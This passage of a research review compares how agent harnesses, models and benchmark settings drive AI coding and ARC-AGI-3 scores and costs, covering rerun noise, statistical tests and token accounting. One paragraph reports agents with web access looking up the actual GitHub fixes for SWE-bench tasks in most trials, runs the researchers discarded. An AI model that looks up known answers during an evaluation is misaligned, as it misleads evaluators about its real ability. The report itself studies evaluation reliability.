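The regression on cost and benchmark had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so those two factors accounted for about half the variation, after a penalty for the number of terms. Adding a constant for each harness improved the fit more than adding a constant for each model. The regression needs the benchmark constants because most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, and without them a harness tested on an easy benchmark would look better than it is.

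The comparison between models and harnesses is uneven. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost term in the baseline already accounts for some of the differences between models. The regression therefore measures only how much the model matters *at a given cost*. Each model also gets one constant for all its benchmarks, even if it is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, while a harness that appears on a single benchmark gets a constant fitted to that benchmark alone. The share of variation that models or harnesses explain also depends on the sample. Gundlach and colleagues had 18 frontier models, and adding a few small, old ones would make models explain more even if the harnesses stayed the same.

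They also found that a specialised harness could, in the strongest cases, match the generalist's accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. That would equal two years of progress in models, by their estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. The earlier analysis found the generalist harness usually cheaper, probably because the two analyses hold different things constant. Kapoor and colleagues compared costs for the same model. Gundlach and colleagues drew a frontier for each harness and compared costs at the same accuracy, so the points they compared may come from different models. If a good harness lets a cheap model do what otherwise takes an expensive one, most of the saving comes from the price of the model, and the models on the original leaderboard differed more than a hundredfold in price per token. Somebody who can change both the harness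 and the model can therefore get the saving, but somebody who keeps the same model shouldn't expect it.

Nearly all of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons are with the leaderboard's generalist harness, in which the model acts only by writing Python code, even to search the web. They point out that many of the same harnesses would have looked spectacular against a baseline without tools. A strong baseline would presumably have made them look ordinary. They also warn that specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

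The average effect of a harness can conceal large differences between benchmarks and models. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, whose questions need web research, it helped some models and hurt others. Kendall's τ measures how well the order of the models survives a change of harness, and is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. The chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so that chance was about 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from random ordering. On SciCode, the order mostly stayed the same. Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, since models with similar scores can trade places when an evaluator merely repeats a run.

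### CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified

The leaderboard's best-known harness effect comes from CORE-Bench Hard. Kapoor's team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the specialised harness from 2024, where it solved 42% of the 45 tasks. In December 2025 they reported that the same model solved 78% in Claude Code. People then checked the remaining failures by hand, found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers, and raised the score to 95%.

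Changing the harness raised the score by 36 percentage points, or about 16 tasks, which is too many to be luck. The regrading added another 17 points with no change to the agent. The full difference between 42 and 95 can't be attributed to the harness, because CORE-Agent's failures would need the same review first.

This case also complicates the finding that specialised harnesses do better. CORE-Agent outscored the generalist harness for most models in the original study, but later scored far below Claude Code, which wasn't designed for CORE-Bench. The generalist harness may have been weak, or CORE-Agent may have been built around the limitations of 2024 models. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, though they say they can't establish this from their data. They found a negative rank correlation between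 CORE-Agent and Claude Code, so models that did better in one tended to do worse in the other. This result is based on few models, because the Claude Code entries all use Claude.

Epoch AI found smaller gaps on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. With 500 tasks, chance alone rarely produces gaps that large. These figures compare the best harness with the worst, so they can only grow as more harnesses are added, and the typical difference between two harnesses is smaller. Epoch AI later upgraded the harness it uses for its own SWE-bench Verified scores, so differences between its old and new scores reflect improvements in both the models and the harness.

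### ARC-AGI-3

A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, originally tested every model in one deliberately plain harness.

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, as it does in Codex. The score on the public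 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize defended its approach by saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But in September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model both with and without them and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

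| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Every Provider Adapter run in the table beats every Standard run on both score and cost. The harness changes the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Effort greatly affects the score when the model has to rebuild its understanding on each turn, but hardly at all when it can keep that understanding. Higher effort also usually made runs cheaper, probably because a model that thinks harder needs fewer turns.

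GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this score came from the Provider Adapter and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness.

This is much stronger evidence of a harness effect than most leaderboard comparisons, because one organisation ran the same model on the same games in both harnesses. It measures how much the score falls when the model loses access to its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI trains its models to use. ChatGPT and Codex already retain that reasoning, and a company that switches between two products that both do so has no reason to expect a gain of 30 points.

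Both the model and the harness made a large difference, although the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests that only the harness did. In the Standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

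### From a gap to a cause

Attributing a score gap to the harness ideally requires running the same models in both harnesses with everything else equal. Leaderboards often lack such matched entries. Suppose one harness has entries only from a model that solves 70% of tasks in any harness, and another only from a model that solves 50%. The first harness then averages 20 points higher, even though the gap comes entirely from the models. A regression can correct for this only if some models ran in both harnesses. The comparison between specialised and generalist harnesses on CORE-Bench meets that condition, but a comparison of all Claude Code entries with all CORE-Agent entries does not.

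When a harness runs on only one benchmark, readers can't separate its effect from its fit to that benchmark. CORE-Agent's prompts direct the model specifically towards reproducing papers, so its results are no evidence of how well it would fix bugs. Readers who want a harness for general use therefore can't find one by averaging scores across benchmarks.

Effort settings are hard to compare because their names don't mean the same thing everywhere. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't disclose the budgets behind its settings. A single step can change the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum effort setting but only ties for first one setting lower.

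Cost also limits which results exist. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, so their data can't show whether the most expensive model would have been worth its price there. Most entries on the leaderboard come from a single run. On a 50-task benchmark, a pass rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone, so a gap of 5 or even 10 points between two entries is weak evidence that one is better. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that a reseller can serve versions compressed to different degrees.

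Of these problems, a bug in one harness exaggerates the difference between harnesses, while a benchmark whose tests reject correct solutions can hide it. Noise can't explain the very large gaps, such as those on CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3, but the small gaps that make up most of any leaderboard could easily come from noise or a difference in settings.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

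A leaderboard that tests every model in one harness *H*₀ compares B(*M*₁, *H*₀) with B(*M*₂, *H*₀). A leaderboard that looks for the best harness for each model compares the highest B(*M*₁, *H*) with the highest B(*M*₂, *H*) among the harnesses people have tried. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much this choice can matter. The Standard scores below come from Faisal, and the best scores come from ARC Prize's results page.

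| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2 on each model's best score. The three models' Standard scores are far apart, but their best scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models.

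The argument for a single harness is that nobody can win by writing better software around the model. ARC Prize says its Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But a shared harness can still favour one company, because models may need different things from it. OpenAI's models lost reasoning that they rely on, and according to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection without the relevant features.

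OpenAI argues that people comparing models should rely on tests that use the same settings as its products, because those match real use. This is reasonable for a customer who will use Codex anyway. But it biases comparisons between models, because a developer that spends more on its harness, or tries more versions of it, will get a higher score. The best of several harnesses may also lead partly by chance, and a harness tried later may score higher still. Until Kapoor's team tried Claude Code, the best known score for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench was 42%, which was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

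Gundlach and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard test every model in the harness people will actually use if it aims to predict performance in practice, and try several harnesses and report the best result if it aims to find the most a model can do. The second aim matters for safety, where underestimating a model may be worse than overestimating it. For a company that has already settled on a harness, a comparison of models inside that harness, with costs included, is more useful than either ranking.

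A leaderboard can also publish both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains which harness is which, but ARC Prize's general results page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. A reader who takes the difference as two months of progress in models will see a rise of 92 points, but the rise in the Standard harness was 55 points.

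## Experiments that swap the whole harness and keep the model

To isolate the effect of a harness, researchers can run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the results. This avoids the mismatched entries of a leaderboard, but a configuration solves a somewhat different set of tasks each time it runs, so the results would differ even if the harnesses were interchangeable. In a study from October 2026, Liu and Han therefore also reran unchanged configurations. If swapping the harness changes the results no more than a rerun does, there is little reason to attribute the difference to the harness.

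### Seven models in three products

Liu and Han compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent using seven models, which ranged from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model they ran on their own servers, to Claude Opus 5.5. They took the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, dropped eight whose tests need a public website, and divided the other 492 into two sets. The hard set is the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. The large set is the other 447, of which 445 gave usable scores. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the large one.

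The agents could reach the model but not the open internet. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 trials. They passed 96% of the trials in which they found it and 71% of those in which they never went online. Liu and Han discarded these runs because a harness with better web tools could have gained from such lookups.

All three harnesses had the same limit of 300 steps. For the two Qwen models, Claude Code was also set to compact its history at about the same length as OpenCode. Most other settings were left at the developers' defaults.

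### How much a rerun changes

On the hard set, the median rerun changed the result of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On the large set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in every harness. Reruns changed the result of 6 to 8% of tasks, and harness swaps changed 7 to 8%.

The flips after a swap went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Equal flip rates alone don't prove that the harnesses are equally good, because if every flip had favoured the same harness, its pass rate would have been 13 percentage points higher than the other's.

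Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. In 12 cases with the Qwen models, two harnesses disagreed on the same task in both rounds of runs. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions, but the agents' edits show a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means two trials edited exactly the same files, pairs of trials scored 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a harness swap and 0.74 after a model swap.

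The flip rate also determines how much a pass rate moves by chance. If reruns flip a share φ of *N* tasks, each flip is equally likely to add or remove a success, so the difference between two runs' pass rates has a standard deviation of

√(φ/*N*).

At a flip rate of 13%, this is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445 tasks. A five-point gap between two single runs on the hard set is therefore unremarkable.

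In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest direct measurement of rerun noise. They tested three models in two research harnesses at two temperature settings, running each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation of a single run was 1.5 points, which by the formula above corresponds to about 22% of tasks flipping. Most of these models are weaker than the ones Liu and Han tested, and their results are less stable.

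The variation was just as large at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make a model repeat itself. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and batches its calculations can change one token, and the rest of the attempt then diverges. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs at temperature zero on a Django task that were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

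Results are even noisier for a team that tests agents on a single job of its own, because it can't average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of model and harness 52 times each, asking the agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. With only three runs of each pairing, the weaker of two would have come out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Reliably telling the harnesses apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

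### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

McNemar's test is the usual test for a paired comparison, in which both harnesses run the same tasks. It considers only the tasks that one harness solves and the other fails. If the harnesses are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one.

Two runs on the hard set disagree on about six tasks. The chance that all six favour the same harness is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which just passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. A split of five to one or worse has a chance of 22%, so it does not count as evidence. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks the test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A rough formula for this second kind of threshold is

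δ ≈ 2.8 · √(φ/*N*),

where 2.8 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as many tasks.

These figures assume that a harness swap flips about 14% of tasks, as it did in the first round of runs. A harness that lost 30 points on some model would flip at least 30% of the tasks, and the test would easily detect that even on the hard set. So 45 tasks are enough to show that a harness is broken, but not to rank three working harnesses on one model.

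When a test finds no significant difference, the two harnesses may be equal, or there may be too few tasks to detect a difference. To tell these cases apart, Liu and Han calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. If it all lies within 5 points, the data are hard to reconcile with either harness leading by more than 5 points. The table shows the differences in pass rate on the large set, in percentage points, with their intervals. A positive number means the first harness named scored higher.

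| Model | Claude Code vs mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

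Eight of the 12 intervals lie within 5 points of zero, and all four exceptions involve OpenCode on a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, and that interval lies within 2 points of zero, even though Claude Code sends the most text with every call and mini-SWE-agent the least. On any one of these models, however, the data are compatible with a difference of 3 points between the two. Liu and Han planned to use a margin of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the large set had run, but readers can apply a different margin to the intervals.

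The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show that a single run can be misleading, even on 445 tasks. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a significant difference even after correcting for the three pairwise comparisons. Over both runs, the difference between those two harnesses was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

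### Two pairings that stand out

The clearest difference is OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the large set. Much of it probably comes from a limit on reply length. OpenCode ended 34 trials when a reply reached 32,000 tokens, often while the model was still reasoning, and 33 of those trials failed. Claude Code also hit its limit, in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one trial to the limit. When Liu and Han left out every task on which either harness hit a limit, OpenCode's deficit fell to 3 to 5 points.

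They then tested this explanation directly. Quadrupling the limit on 73 affected tasks raised OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain that would occur by chance about 8% of the time. They also reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, 33 of them after a reply that was too long, with and without Claude Code's instruction to continue. The pass rate was 63% with the instruction and 59% without it. Since OpenCode had failed all of these tasks the first time, whether a reply grows too long evidently depends a lot on luck, which makes the effect of the limit hard to measure.

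The largest difference in the other direction was with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, where OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each run and mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 percentage points (90% interval 7 to 23), but the true gap is probably smaller, because this was the largest of 21 noisy comparisons on the hard set. With the same model on the large set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. There is better evidence that OpenCode's standing against other harnesses depends on the model. A test of whether its advantage or disadvantage was the same for all seven models gave p-values of 0.013 and 0.019 in its comparisons with the other two harnesses, before any correction for multiple tests.

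With the two models that Liu and Han added later, OpenCode had the highest pass rate on the hard set. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes an earlier version of the study with five models. The only clear harness effect in that version was OpenCode's loss on Qwen3.8-27B, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenCode was the weakest of the three harnesses.

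### Where the extra cost comes from

Costs differed more clearly than pass rates, but the pattern again varied by model. The table shows the average cost per trial at the vendors' list prices. Where there are two numbers, the second comes from a rerun.

| Model and task set | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 2.09 | 3.2 / 4.0 |
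| HY4-Preview, hard (yuan) | 2.41 / 1.63 | 4.13 / 3.20 | 2.86 / 2.42 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, large (yuan) | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

The ranking changes from row to row. OpenCode is the cheapest on three of the models but the most expensive on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's hard tasks.

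Liu and Han trace the differences to the preamble, the history that the harness retains, and the number of steps. All three contribute on GLM-5.3-Flash. With this model, Claude Code averages 88 calls per trial at about 75,000 input tokens each, or 6.6 million in total. mini-SWE-agent averages 80 calls of about 46,000 tokens, or 3.7 million, and OpenCode averages 55 calls of about 35,000 tokens, or 1.9 million.

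Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent take a similar number of steps, so most of the difference between them comes from the size of each call. Claude Code's longer preamble accounts for slightly more than half of the extra tokens per call. Most of the rest is text the model has written, apparently including its private reasoning, which Claude Code seems to send back with later calls. Liu and Han inferred this from the token counts, not from direct observation. The output of commands and file searches contributes little to the difference, since a single result is about the same size in all three harnesses.

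With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps affects token use more than the length of the preamble does. mini-SWE-agent takes 141 steps per trial and Claude Code takes 104, and each step makes the history longer. As a result, mini-SWE-agent uses the most tokens even though it has the shortest preamble.

Cache discounts don't explain why the gap is so large on GLM-5.3-Flash. At the vendor's own prices, Claude Code's tokens on that model cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent's. At DeepSeek's prices, which discount cached input much more, the ratio would be 2.09.

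The experiment is too small to show whether Claude Code solves enough extra tasks on GLM-5.3-Flash to justify its higher cost. Over two runs on the hard set, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode succeeded in 36 at 1.36 yuan. Each of the five extra successes cost about 25 yuan, or a few dollars, but the difference may be luck, in which case the extra money bought nothing. Because tokens are cheap compared with programmers' time, even a difference in pass rate too small to detect can matter more to a buyer than a threefold difference in cost.

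### Vendors' harnesses with their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI can adapt their harnesses to their own models, so these harnesses might work better with those models than general ones do. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two general harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result. Triframe makes several model calls before each step, some to suggest actions and others to rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action.

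Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than METR's own harnesses. When METR resampled its results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of samples, almost exactly a tie. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the METR harness that seems to suit the model better. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result.

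METR suggests that the products do no better because their developers design them for use with a person. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work for a user who wasn't there. The test is therefore weak evidence of how helpful Codex is to a programmer who can accept such an offer.

Liu and Han also found at most a small advantage from running a model in its developer's own harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 2 points more of the large set in Claude Code than in either of the other harnesses, but the difference was not significant after correction, and Claude Code had no lead on the hard set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line harness and 19 to 23 in the other three.

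If models have seen a public benchmark's tasks in training, their scores could hide a harness's real advantage. To avoid this, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used a private suite of 256 tasks, 179 from four private codebases and 77 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. The experiment compared the software kits behind Claude Code and Codex with deepagents, an open harness that works with any vendor's model. Each configuration attempted 80 of the tasks twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for these differences extend 7 to 10 points from zero on at least one side, so either harness could still have a substantial advantage.

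The two harnesses tied on Opus 4.8 because large differences in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the 61 codebase tasks and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks. Randomly shuffling the "codebase" and "contest" labels produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 didn't show the pattern because it solved every contest task in both harnesses. A new experiment designed to test the pattern is needed. If it holds up, a benchmark average would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes.

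The comparison also depends on how unfinished work is scored. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 trials, while Anthropic's harness reached it in one. In 11 of the 32, the code was already correct when time ran out, and Arjmandi counted these as successes. The rule in an early design document was to count every timeout as a failure, which would have put Anthropic's harness ahead by nearly 6 points. The two harnesses therefore tie for someone who can collect the code after 20 minutes, but Anthropic's is better for someone who needs the agent to finish by itself.

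### Other harnesses and other work

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. It then used mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another open-source harness, to run three open-weight models on the resulting 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
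| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness hardly changes the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but both models solve 96% of the tasks, which leaves little room for a difference. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scores 6 to 8 points lower in Pi than in the other harnesses. This could mean that weaker models depend more on the harness, or just that Pi works badly with Inkling. Three models are too few to tell.

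Dan and colleagues also split the variation in whether an attempt succeeds by source. Differences between tasks account for 32% of it, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3%, and the pairing of model and harness for another 0.4%. Almost all of the remaining 65% is variation from one attempt to another. The model's share is small partly because all three models solve nearly everything, so these percentages would not carry over to a benchmark with weaker models or harder tasks. But they show why a harness effect is hard to measure from a few attempts.

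*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a similar range of pass rates on command-line tasks. It ran two models once each in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness. MiniMax M2.5 solved 46% in OpenCode and OpenHands and 38% in Goose. If 13% of tasks switch between pass and fail on a rerun, that 8-point gap is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the change in score expected from rerunning the same harness.

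The harnesses failed in different ways. OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. Some of the difference comes from the setup, because Goose and OpenHands were limited to 40 turns and OpenCode had only a time limit. The remaining differences matter to users because a wrong answer takes more checking than no answer.

Outside coding, the harness made even less difference to quality. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) contains 100 tasks created with investment bankers, such as building a valuation model or a slide deck for a client. An automated grader checks each result against about 150 criteria and awards partial credit, which makes the scores steadier than pass rates. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100 in OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. The standard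 deviation over three runs was between 0.2 and 1.5 points, so a harness effect of 5 points would have been obvious. The harnesses differed more in speed. GPT-5.2 took almost 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode, and the extra time brought no gain in quality.

Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of their harnesses on two other kinds of office work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 questions about financial data, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

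### Unreliable token counts

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, the most dramatic difference in these experiments. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, OpenCode used 1,147,740 tokens and Goose used 28,142. But Goose's figure is suspiciously low. It equals about 13,500 tokens per trial, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone, and Goose also has to send the model its instructions and the conversation so far. OpenCode's figure, about 26,000 tokens per turn, is in the normal range.

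Goose's total therefore probably leaves out much of the text that it sends repeatedly. The paper lists accounting differences among the likely causes of the gap. Lau and colleagues ran the same two harnesses with other models and found OpenCode faster and cheaper, which also supports this explanation.

Arjmandi discovered a similar error after publication. Some harnesses include cached tokens in their input token count, and others report them separately. The analysis program added cached tokens to the input count in both cases, so it counted them twice for the first group. For example, it would record 1,950 input tokens for a trial that used 1,000, of which 950 involved the cache. The original paper reported cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8 between deepagents and the vendors' harnesses. The corrected ratios per solved task are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5.

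Even the corrected figure for Opus 4.8 is uncertain, because 58 runs ended without recording their token use. The balance of the Anthropic account fell by $989, but the surviving records account for only $701. Per solved task, deepagents cost 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's harness if deepagents was responsible for all the missing spending, but only 0.7 times as much if Anthropic's harness was. On the OpenAI account, where few records were missing, the corrected calculation came within 4% of the actual charges. Any evaluator can easily check estimated costs against the bill in this way.

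The provider can also make a large difference to cost. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job with the same model would cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of this gap arose because the provider reused cached input far more for Pi than for Claude Code. In Liu and Han's experiments, nearly all input came from the cache in all three harnesses, which may be why their largest cost gap was only fourfold. A company that uses models through a reseller should therefore measure its costs there rather than rely on published ratios.

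### Why leaderboards show larger gaps

The largest gaps on leaderboards often involve a harness with a serious handicap, such as the loss of the model's reasoning in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are mature products that many people have debugged on this kind of task. Once a harness lets the model read files, run commands and see the results, the model may be able to make up for most other differences.

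Controlled experiments can also produce large gaps when the harnesses are less evenly matched. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the coding model Devstral-2 in their own minimal harness and in R2E-Gym, a research harness with more features. The model solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in the minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Each figure is the average of ten runs, so chance can't explain the difference. The paper is about randomness and doesn't investigate the cause of the gap, but the result is a reason not to assume that any reasonable harness will do.

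The connection between a harness and a benchmark can affect scores as much as the harness itself. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. On a leaderboard, problems like this can be mistaken for effects of the harness, so careful experimenters find and fix them before comparing scores. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Liu and Han installed OpenCode's search program in advance because OpenCode normally downloads it at first use and the agents were offline.

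The same care makes the results less representative of some users. A company that connects a harness to an unusual model or an internal network may run into the problems the researchers removed. All these experiments also cover only a handful of harnesses, mostly on programming tasks that an agent attempts once and alone.

These experiments also can't reliably detect small improvements. According to Liu and Han, the Chinese company Zhipu AI advertises that its harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with Zhipu's own model. If swapping harnesses changes the result on 14% of tasks, detecting a gain of that size four times in five with one run of each harness would take about 1,900 tasks, almost four times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes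 about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36.

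## Experiments that vary models and harnesses together

Swapping the harness on one model shows how much the harness changes the score, but not whether a different model would have changed it more. To compare the two, researchers use a crossed design, which runs every chosen model in every chosen harness on the same tasks. The scores form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each harness, and each score is the sum of four parts:

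score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

A model's effect is its average score over all the harnesses minus the overall average. A harness's effect is its average score over all the models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects, so it is positive when a model does better in a harness than the two effects alone would give. Averaging the squares of each of these three quantities gives its variance, in squared percentage points. If every model is run in every harness, the three variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

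### The argument from feedback control

Zhang and colleagues make the boldest claim, that on long tasks, among models of comparable strength, the harness and its interaction with the model together often account for more of the variance than the model does.

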